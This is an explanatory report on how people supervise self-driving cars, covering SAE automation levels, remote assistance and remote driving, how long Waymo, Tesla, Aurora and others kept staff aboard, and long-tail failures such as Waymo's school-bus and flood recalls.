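# Human Supervision of Self-Driving Cars: Why It Has Lasted and What Others Can Learn

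## What does a human supervisor of a self-driving car do?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose sensors and software can do all the driving for at least part of a trip. Companies have tested such cars on public roads since about 2009, and people still supervise or support them from the driver's seat, the passenger seat, a second car behind, or a desk hundreds of miles away. These jobs have little in common, though people often talk about them as if they were the same. A person with a foot over the brake may have a second or two to catch an error, while a person responding to a stationary robotaxi's request for help can take longer without anyone getting hurt.

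### The driving task and the fallback

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching for and reacting to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task excludes choosing the destination and route. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis.

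Almost every automated driving system (ADS) is designed to work only in certain conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. These conditions are called its operational design domain. One system might drive only in freeway traffic jams, while another might drive within a mapped city centre.

Sooner or later, a sensor fails or the car reaches the edge of its domain. In the response, called the fallback, either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so an ADS can handle a traffic jam well and still have no dependable way to get off the road when its radar fails.

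A minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, either. Under SAE International's definition, a car may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its own lane. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that such a stop can still carry an unacceptable risk. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. This was unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

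### Levels 2 to 4: who notices, who responds

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a human could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision, and they differ in who has to notice when something goes wrong and who has to respond.

Level 2 is a form of driver assistance that SAE International calls "partial driving automation." The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. The car may make an error without warning, so the driver must always be ready to take over.

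At Level 3, conditional automation, the ADS drives and normally detects when it reaches its limits. It then alerts a person in the car, who must take over. Under the 2021 definitions, the ADS keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after that alert. The person must still notice some problems without an alert, since SAE International's new edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026) describes Level 3 as needing human driving "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". If the person never responds, the vehicle may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane. Some Level 3 systems can also pull onto a free shoulder by themselves, but they cannot guarantee it.

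At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) has to do both jobs within its domain. The 2026 wording is "human driving not needed to mitigate risk", which leaves open whether the car can finish its trip.

The level applies to the feature in use, so a single car can offer Level 2 on city streets and Level 3 in a freeway traffic jam. It also describes the role the design assigns to the person, even if the person doesn't perform it. Someone who watches a film while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver, but is failing to supervise the car.

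### Eight human roles

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can do | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | The road, directly | Steer, brake and accelerate at any moment | No guaranteed warning |
| Level 3 fallback user | Anything, until the alert | Resume driving or bring the car to a stop | At least several seconds after the alert |
| Safety driver (trained employee in the driver's seat) | The road, directly | Take over all the controls | No guaranteed warning |
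| Safety monitor (employee aboard, often in another seat) | The road, directly | Stop the vehicle, usually without steering it | No guaranteed warning |
| Follower in a chase car | The vehicle from behind | Order a stop if the equipment allows; reach the vehicle quickly | No guaranteed warning, and a radio delay |
| Remote assistant | Camera views and the software's question or plan | Answer, approve or suggest a path | Usually seconds, while the ADS keeps control |
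| Remote driver | Delayed video | Steer, brake and accelerate over a network | Fractions of a second while moving |
| Field staff | The stopped vehicle, in person | Drive it away, arrange a tow, help riders and police | Minutes, typically |

A Level 2 driver and a safety driver sit in the same seat with the same pedals, and neither is warned before they need to step in. At 65 mph a car travels about 95 feet per second, so it would cover about 190 feet while either driver took two seconds to react. The safety driver, however, is a trained worker whose job is to catch the errors of a system that its makers may intend to run without supervision one day.

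A safety monitor in the passenger seat has no more time to react than someone in the driver's seat and has less effective controls. On a fast road, a sudden stop can be the wrong response. A person following in a chase car is even less able to intervene, because the self-driving car blocks part of their view and any stop command has to travel over a radio link. A chase car seems better suited to reaching a stranded vehicle and shielding it from traffic than to preventing a collision.

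### Advice and control

Remote assistance and remote driving are easy to confuse, and companies have an interest in how the public tells them apart. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes SAE International's definitions of both. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a vehicle whose automated driving system (ADS) has met a situation it cannot manage, while remote driving is real-time performance of some or all of the driving task. The paper distinguishes them by how the ADS processes what the person sends. If it treats the input as advice, it still plans and carries out the manoeuvre itself, whereas in remote driving the person does this.

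In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked self-driving vehicle companies how their remote staff work. Replying for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that its specialists give a truck information or advice, which the truck acts on only when it can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox, which develop or operate passenger vehicles, described much the same arrangement in their letters. All of them said that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

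Tesla's operators may change a vehicle's path, move it a short way forwards or backwards, and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system caps their speed at 10 mph. Tesla said in a letter that it allows this so operators can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field employee.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained employee can use it to prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training. Still, a person who chooses when a car moves and at what steering angle is doing more than answering a question. Shi and colleagues report a third category from earlier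 work, "remote intervention", for acts such as ordering a safe stop or releasing a car to continue. This term fits some of these cases better than either of the two standard terms.

Most of this comes from the companies themselves. Waymo's description has had one outside check, a 2025 audit of its programme by the certification firm TÜV SÜD. The audit included whether the work met the industry definition of remote assistance, and Waymo says TÜV SÜD confirmed that practice matched the guidance.

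Delay matters far more for driving a car remotely than for advising it. Waymo reported a median one-way transmission time of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay affects every steering movement a remote driver makes, but it hardly matters for a remote assistant, because the ADS keeps steering and braking based on what its own sensors detect.

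### One blocked lane, four arrangements

For example, a lorry surrounded by cones might be unloading on a city street with one lane in each direction, so a car can only get past by crossing the centre line.

In a Level 2 car, the driver makes all the important decisions. If a lorry is blocking the lane, the system may or may not slow down, and the driver has to notice whether it does. The driver then judges whether the law allows crossing the lane line, checks for oncoming traffic and steers round the lorry.

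When a test car with a safety driver is in the same situation, the software first decides whether to wait or pull out, and the safety driver then decides whether to let it. The safety driver's decision is awkward because taking over early avoids danger but leaves the engineers unsure whether the software would have coped, while taking over late can end in a crash. Any takeover counts as a disengagement, a switch from automated to human control during testing.

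A robotaxi with remote assistance would stop or slow down and send a request, which might include a plan. At May Mobility, for instance, assistants can approve a choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. The assistant looks at the camera views and agrees to the path or proposes another. The ADS checks the path again as the car starts to move. Waymo has published a video of its car holding back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the assistant never replies, the car can stay where it is, which protects the passenger but holds up the traffic behind. If advice cannot solve the problem, the company may send field staff.

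In a remotely driven car, the remote driver watches by video and makes all the decisions that the Level 2 driver made. The car may have had a remote driver from the start, or its ADS may have handed over for this stretch only and will resume driving after the cones. Some designs add automatic braking that can override the remote driver. If the connection drops halfway past the lorry, the remote driver loses control, and the ADS is outside the conditions it was designed for, which is why it handed over. Brettin and colleagues therefore argue that a car should allow remote operation only where an onboard system can still bring it to an adequate stop.

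Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, prefer remote driving for roadworks and crash scenes because a person can take over while the car is moving, whereas assistance works only once it has stopped. That claim about assistance is too broad. Most of Motional's requests do come when the car is stopped or moving very slowly, but Waymo says its cars request context even when they could proceed, keep driving in the meantime, and usually resolve the question before anyone answers. Hans also works for Vay, which sells remote driving. The argument for remote driving is stronger on long stretches without usable lane markings, where a series of suggestions is a poor substitute for a driver.

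### What a supervisor has to know

A supervisor helping a car past the lorry and its cones also needs to know traffic law, including whether the car may cross that line and whether a temporary sign or a worker's hand signal overrides the permanent markings. Remote assistants may be helping a car in a city where they have never driven. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve. Tesla looks for candidates who already know the local driving laws, and Zoox gives its staff further training whenever its service area grows or their tools change.

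A supervisor needs to know not only the road but also how the particular system tends to fail, which changes with the software. Unusual static obstacles accounted for around 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022, but about 6 per cent by March 2026. An assistant who trained in 2022 and never retrained would be watching for the wrong problems. Waymo certifies its remote assistants separately for each type of request and recertifies them every six months. Motional's initial training takes about 60 days. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, has published a common baseline for training and assessing remote assistants (AVSC, 2026), but companies don't have to follow it. The private owner of a Level 2 car generally needs only an ordinary driving licence, and has to learn the system's weaknesses by using it.

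### Why driverless cars still need people

SAE International defines driverless operation as operation in which nobody aboard is a driver or a fallback user. The definition does not mention people outside the car. A stricter and more useful definition also excludes operation in which someone in a chase car is assigned to intervene, since the car is still supervised. Even under the stricter definition, people still have to check that each vehicle is fit to go out, dispatch it, deal with the police, respond to breakdowns and repair it.

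A Level 4 automated driving system must be able to keep risk down without a human driver, if necessary by stopping the car, and someone then has to help the stopped car and any passenger inside. At Waymo, a senior team in the United States handles collisions, talks to riders and police, and arranges towing. German law defines a comparable role, the "Technical Supervisor", who is responsible for an automated vehicle's compliance with traffic rules without watching it all the time. One person can therefore serve many cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles.

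### Who does what in late 2026

Level 2 is the usual level of automation in private cars. *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, cites a Chinese ministry figure from July 2026 that 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles, presumably new ones, had Level 2 systems. All those cars depend on a driver who watches the road. China's mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect only on 1 July 2027.

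The letters of February and March 2026 remain the fullest public comparison of commercial fleets. Waymo and Zoox say they carry passengers with remote assistance but no remote driving. Aurora says it hauls freight the same way, with assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin combines remote assistance with direct remote control at low speed. Vay and the Czech company Roboauto sell remote driving, either as the main way of operating a vehicle or as a backup to an ADS. Even Waymo, the most established service, still lists among its staff professional safety drivers who validate its technology.

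## How long have driverless programmes kept a person in the car?

Google's self-driving project began testing on public roads in 2009 with a safety driver at the wheel. Its successor, Waymo, opened rides without a safety driver to the public in October 2020, about 11 years later. The other main programmes took less time, but none took much less than five years.

| Programme | First road tests, with a driver | First drive with nobody aboard to take over | First service to the public or customers that way | Tests to service |
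|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, later Waymo | 2009 | October 2015 (a single ride in Austin); regular tests from late 2017 | October 2020, Phoenix area | About 11 years |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | December 2015 | August 2022 at the latest | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing | About 6 years 8 months |
| Zoox | About 2017 | February 2023, with employees as passengers | September 2025, Las Vegas | About 8 years |
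| Aurora's trucks | 2020 | April 2025 | April 2025, freight between Dallas and Houston | About 5 years |
| Tesla | October 2020, by customers using a Level 2 beta | June 2025 (a single delivery); regular tests from December 2025 | January 2026, Austin, with chase cars | About 5 years 3 months |

The companies announced most of these dates themselves, and the dates don't all mark the same thing. Tesla's start date is the most debatable. Its customers began supervising its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads in October 2020, doing without pay much of what Waymo paid safety drivers to do. Tesla kept a person in every car for seven months if we count from the launch of its robotaxi service in June 2025, and for nearly five years longer if we include its customers' supervised driving.

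The end dates also need care. Transport Topics' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) dates Waymo's driverless rides around Phoenix to late 2018, but the service Waymo opened that December still had safety drivers. In May 2021, Baidu began selling rides in a Beijing park with the driver's seat empty but an employee in the passenger seat. Zoox carried the public for free until August 2026, when a federal exemption let it charge for rides in Las Vegas in its cars without steering wheels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026).

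Later programmes also started with much of what Google had learned. Chris Urmson led Google's project before he co-founded Aurora, and in *Aurora Delivers* (2025) he lists half a dozen other companies that people he once managed went on to found or lead. Aurora's five years are therefore weak evidence that a company starting from nothing could do it as quickly.

### Tesla in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service to invited riders in June 2025, using Model Ys with a safety monitor aboard each car (S&P Global, *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*, 2025). The monitor sat in the front passenger seat and sometimes had to act. Fortune (2025) quoted a rider who called a 42-minute trip that July "almost perfect", except that the monitor had to intervene at a railway crossing. Even with monitors aboard, Tesla reported nine crashes in six months that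 year.

In December 2025 Tesla began testing cars with nobody inside. On 22 January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced public rides with no monitor in the car. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, specified that Tesla was mixing "a few" such cars into a fleet that otherwise kept its monitors. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* and Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, then described a rider's video of other Teslas, with staff inside, following the unmonitored ones.

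Tesla took the monitor out of the car in January 2026. This was a substantive change, but Tesla still used chase cars, which count as supervision, so it is generous to say that supervision ended then. It is unclear when the chase cars stopped.

Over the next few months Tesla removed monitors from some cars in other cities, including Dallas in April and Miami in July. The best evidence that it had removed them from all its Austin cars came in August 2026. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced project, logged 170 rides across 54 cars over two weeks, none with a monitor aboard.

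Those 170 rides weren't a random sample. If they had been, supervised rides would probably have made up less than 2 per cent of the total. Most of the data comes from riders whose phones log their trips, and the project's creator, Ethan McKanna, had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. A week earlier the site had shown only 28 unmonitored cars across six markets, but McKanna had since improved his sources, so some of the apparent growth was better counting. Still, riders posting on Reddit and X described the same change, and it would be odd for 54 cars to turn up without a single monitor if Tesla were still using many.

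The count covers only people in the car, so it leaves out remote operators. That same month a passenger filmed a Tesla with no monitor on board as it drove through a row of plastic posts, and nobody outside Tesla knows whether a remote operator had approved the move. The crash figures on Tesla's safety page include crashes while a remote operator was assisting or controlling the car, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

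Tesla's own figures show that its mileage with no one aboard has grown quickly. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) gives 380,000 miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September. Tesla's safety page listed 3.1 million by 18 October, about two-thirds of them in Austin. The page leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars still carry a safety driver, as TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) notes.

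On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous miles", which may be a different measure from the counter on its safety page. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised trips or testing. The counter stood at about 3.6 million miles on 25 October, having risen by roughly half a million in a week. To reach 10 million by 2 December, it would have had to rise more than twice as fast on average. This is possible, because the fleet was growing fast, but Tesla hasn't shown that it happened.

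### A car with no seat for a supervisor

Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, joined the Austin service in September 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, immediately opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it. Public rides began in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), and were due to begin in Miami in December. Texas had 773 Cybercabs on its register of automated vehicles by mid-November, though not all of them were necessarily carrying riders.

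Tesla has also begun selling the Cybercab to selected private buyers for $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*). It aimed to make the first deliveries in December. An owner could not take over from the software even if they were watching the road.

Yet Tesla still tests the Cybercab on freeways with a driver at a steering wheel. In September one of these test cars hit another vehicle at about 53 mph in Philadelphia, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The passenger service in Austin uses the same model with nobody in charge aboard, but it runs at low speeds and stays off freeways.

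### Aurora's observer

Aurora ran its first driverless commercial haul on 27 April 2025, a round trip between Dallas and Houston. Urmson, its chief executive, rode in the back and spent part of the trip watching YouTube. Nineteen days later he announced that a person would sit in the driver's seat again.

According to *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025), PACCAR, which built the trucks, wanted someone in the front seat "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Aurora considered this unnecessary but agreed, and moved an observer, who already rode in the back on some trips, to the front. Aurora later told the trade press that no safety or technical problem had prompted the request, which seems hard to reconcile with Urmson's mention of prototype parts. Perhaps Aurora meant that nothing had gone wrong with its own system.

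Accounts also differ on what the observer could do. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) says the person would "be able to intervene if needed". Urmson says the observer would not operate the vehicle, and an Aurora spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers do not intervene while the truck drives itself. Their job was to watch and to help get the truck moving again if it pulled over.

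Both accounts could be true, since someone in the driver's seat of an ordinary truck can reach the controls whatever their instructions are. If Aurora's description is right, the trucks were still driverless in the strict sense, because nobody aboard had the job of intervening. Outsiders had no easy way to check that, and investors seem to have given the claim little weight. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who said carriers, shippers and investors kept naming a cab without even a passive observer as the benchmark.

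Aurora removed the observer by changing trucks. On 22 July 2026, almost 15 months after its first driverless haul, it launched a new fleet of International LT trucks with nobody in the front seats. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that a roadside assistance worker may ride in the back on some trips, but Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises. Aurora's truck-making partners PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved running their vehicles without an observer.

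By then Aurora had 10 driverless routes and had logged nearly 440,000 driverless miles, most of them presumably with an observer in the cab. In late October the company had more than 20 new trucks built and about to join the fleet, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

### One place at a time

A company usually stops supervising its vehicles only on certain roads at first, at certain hours, in certain weather and with one kind of vehicle. It usually brings trained staff back when any of these conditions changes.

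Waymo has the longest record. From October 2020, its cars carried the public around Phoenix without a safety driver. In San Francisco, however, it used safety drivers when it began offering rides to selected members of the public in August 2021. Employees could ride without one from March 2022, and Waymo began extending those rides to the public late that year. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after five years of driverless driving on city streets in Phoenix. For part of that time, its driverless freeway rides were for employees only.

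New vehicles go through the same steps. Waymo began testing its sixth generation of sensors and computers with specialists aboard in 2024 and didn't run it without them until early 2026, although the previous generation was already carrying paying passengers with no specialist in the car. Among other things, the specialists check whether software that worked with one set of sensors still works with different sensors in different positions.

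Waymo now adds cities much faster. It served six metropolitan areas in January 2026 and 14 cities by early September. Waymo prepares several cities at once, so this doesn't prove that each one now needs less supervised driving, but such growth would have been very hard with a two-year wait in each city.

A company's driverless service can also shrink after launch. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026, and in November California barred it from the state's freeways after its cars drove into a closed construction zone, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports. Its cars kept running on surface streets.

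Aurora's trucks have followed a similar pattern, though darkness and weather have mattered more than neighbourhoods. From the start of 2023, Aurora delivered more than 3,000 loads at night, over 700,000 miles, with operators aboard. It first let trucks drive at night without them in the summer of 2025. It validated night driving and its routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo separately. In its early months of driverless service, Aurora had not validated its trucks for rain, so a truck that met bad weather would end its trip and pull over.

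The table's dates for first public service therefore depend on the place and the type of trip. Waymo's October 2020 date is correct for part of greater Phoenix, but the date for San Francisco is about two years later. For freeway trips it is late 2025, and that change was later reversed.

### Forecasts and what happened

In a TED talk in March 2015 Urmson, then still at Google, said that his elder son was 11 and would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, which meant the autumn of 2019. He said that he and his team were committed to making sure his son would not need one. By then Waymo was starting to give a small group of riders in the Phoenix suburbs trips with nobody at the wheel, and it opened the service to the public a year later. Urmson's timing was nearly right for the first passenger trips without a driver, but far too early for a teenager to do without a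 licence, because the cars would have had to work almost everywhere his son wanted to go.

Musk said repeatedly in 2025 that Tesla would offer rides without monitors before the end of the year. By then Tesla had managed only tests and internal rides. The first public rides without monitors came on 22 January 2026, three weeks late, or later if rides with a chase car don't count. The forecast was fairly good by the standards of this industry.

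Musk's forecasts of scale were much worse. In July 2025 he estimated that half the US population might have access to autonomous Tesla rides by the end of the year. At that point, Tesla's only robotaxi service without someone in the driver's seat was in Austin, whose metropolitan area has less than 1 per cent of the population. Every public ride there still had a monitor. He also predicted 500 vehicles by the end of the year, but McKanna's tracker had found only 32 by then. Tesla passed 500 in 2026 and had 970 vehicles on the Texas register by late October. Musk was right that Tesla could build the cars and would remove the monitors, but he greatly underestimated how long it would take to launch the same service in other cities.

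Aurora's forecast was narrower. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, it planned to haul freight without the observer in the second quarter of 2026. It did so 22 days after the quarter ended, using the International trucks as predicted. Aurora had more control over this outcome than Musk had over his, since it needed one new truck to pass its tests on a route it already knew.

In January 2026, Waymo planned to add 10 US cities by the end of the year. By early September it had added eight, going from six to 14 with almost four months left, so the plan was realistic even if Waymo finishes slightly short. The plan did not specify which roads the cars could use in the new cities, and as of November the service there did not include freeways.

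Aurora's next target is 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026. It did not expect production to reach 20 trucks a week until early December, which would add about 80 that month. Aurora will probably miss the target unless its older trucks count towards the total or November's output was high.

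## Why do self-driving cars still meet situations they cannot handle?

Self-driving cars handle most of the situations they meet. The rest belong to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, such as a sofa in the road, a funeral procession, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers can usually prepare a car for any one of these, but there are too many to prepare for one at a time, and engineers discover some only once the car is driving without a safety driver.

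### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation that a self-driving car cannot handle, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones are unknown. The car would then meet one of these situations every 1,000 miles on average. If engineers fixed 100 of the 10,000 kinds, they would remove only 1 per cent of the encounters, and the average distance between encounters would grow to about 1,010 miles.

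A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 4,000 of these encounters a week, or about one every 1,000 miles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's fleet at an estimated 2,000 vehicles, driving about 2 million miles a week in total. That is about 1,000 miles per car, so at the same rate each car would have about one encounter a week. Most would probably end with the car waiting or asking for help.

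Supervised testing would miss most of these situations. A test programme of 1 million miles, a distance the fleet in the example drives in under two days, has about a one in ten chance of meeting any particular kind. Roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 kinds would therefore not have come up before the safety drivers left.

The example is simplified, because some situations are much rarer than others. If there were a million more kinds that each occurred once in 10 billion miles, together they would cause another 400 encounters a week. But the fleet would meet any particular one only about once in 48 years, so engineers would hardly ever see one of those problems twice. Encounters also cluster, since a flood or a power cut, like the one in San Francisco in December 2025, can leave many cars in trouble at once.

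### Four ways to get a situation wrong

A self-driving car can fail because it does not perceive something, misinterprets what it perceives, does not predict what people will do, or does not detect its own uncertainty.

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove round the front of a school bus while children were getting off. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. That may be true, but a human driver who saw a stationary school bus with children beside it would probably guess that the lights were on.

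A car may also detect an object correctly but misinterpret it. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something different from one on a post. A driver who stops at a sign on a post can go when the way is clear, but a driver who stops for a school bus has to wait until its sign folds away.

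Predicting people is hard even when the software recognises everything in view. NHTSA (2026) reports that on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) established from video that the car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked. Waymo says it had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child. The car may not have been able to see the child sooner, but there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly in case a child appeared.

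A driverless car requests help from a remote assistant when its software has low confidence in its reading of the scene. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent. The car requests help if the software assigns a 60 per cent probability to its reading that a bus is parked, but drives on without alerting an assistant if it assigns 99 per cent to a reading that is wrong. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent would produce more requests, many of them unnecessary, and would still miss that error. The software's confidence therefore has to match how often it is right, even in scenes unlike its training data, where engineers have the fewest examples to check it against.

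### School buses and the incomplete fix

Fixing one fault may not stop the behaviour the public sees, because several faults can cause the same behaviour. If three different faults can make a car pass a stopped school bus, removing one leaves the other two. A fix or an improvement can also create a new fault, because changing one part of the software alters the input to other parts, which may then behave in ways nobody tested.

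Waymo's school-bus trouble began with such a change. Its cars had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that the feature did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the path, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

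NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a media report of the Atlanta incident. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving. Waymo's engineers traced the fault that month, and the company tested a fix and sent it to the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

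The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to count violations by Waymo's cars. Its letter to Waymo (Austin ISD, 2025) listed 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

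That explanation doesn't account for the later violations. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* reports a 20th citation in Austin after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* counts 24 violations by mid-January 2026. Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

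Education Week (2026) reported that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused Austin's request. The company had said it believed its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman estimated that they had been perhaps 10 times worse. Neither claim is strong evidence, because Waymo was judging its own work and Koopman calls his figure a back-of-the-envelope one.

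The violations probably continued because they had several causes. The recall addressed one, in which a car wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus. Waymo had given a different reason for the Atlanta incident, and it later worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This suggests that its cars also had trouble recognising the signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another cause. On 12 January, a car stopped correctly and asked for help, but a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers were a low standard for comparison in this case.

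On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier Waymo recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

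Both statements can be true. The repair was finished only about two months after the faulty software was widely released, and the query came almost a year after the repair. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the repair even if they had become much less frequent. But if the fix had been complete, there would have been hardly any incidents after it.

Waymo's clean record since March is meaningful evidence, because at Austin's earlier rate, the perhaps 20 school weeks between April and early November would have brought about 30 violations. But citations depend on someone recording the car. Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents, which could mean good driving or little monitoring.

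### Flooded streets

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down instead of stopping. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

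Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed their operational design domain, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep them off faster roads that might flood. It told NHTSA it was still developing the final remedy.

The restrictions failed a month later in Atlanta, where streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued an alert. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how a car carrying one of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, got stuck three times on a 20-minute trip that took two and a half hours. At one point the car took the lane with deeper water while other cars were getting through in the next lane. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

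Waymo had more warning in San Francisco on 18 November. It followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The mayor still counted at least five Waymo cars stranded in flooded streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes cars blocking intersections, apparently because they could not drive through the water or were avoiding it. Blocking a street is usually better than driving into a creek, but software that makes cars more cautious about water may also leave more of them blocking streets.

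Waymo withdrew its cars before the next storm. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company stopped service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after discussing the forecast with the city for several days. When people decide that conditions are too difficult for a whole fleet, they are also supervising it.

### Do learned driving models shrink the tail?

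Many recent systems use an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path and is often trained to imitate recorded human driving. Optimists expect a good enough model to handle situations it was not trained on. In the earlier example, fixing 100 kinds of situation removed 1 per cent of encounters. A model that could handle half of the 10,000 kinds would remove half of the encounters at once, including some that no engineer had thought to list.

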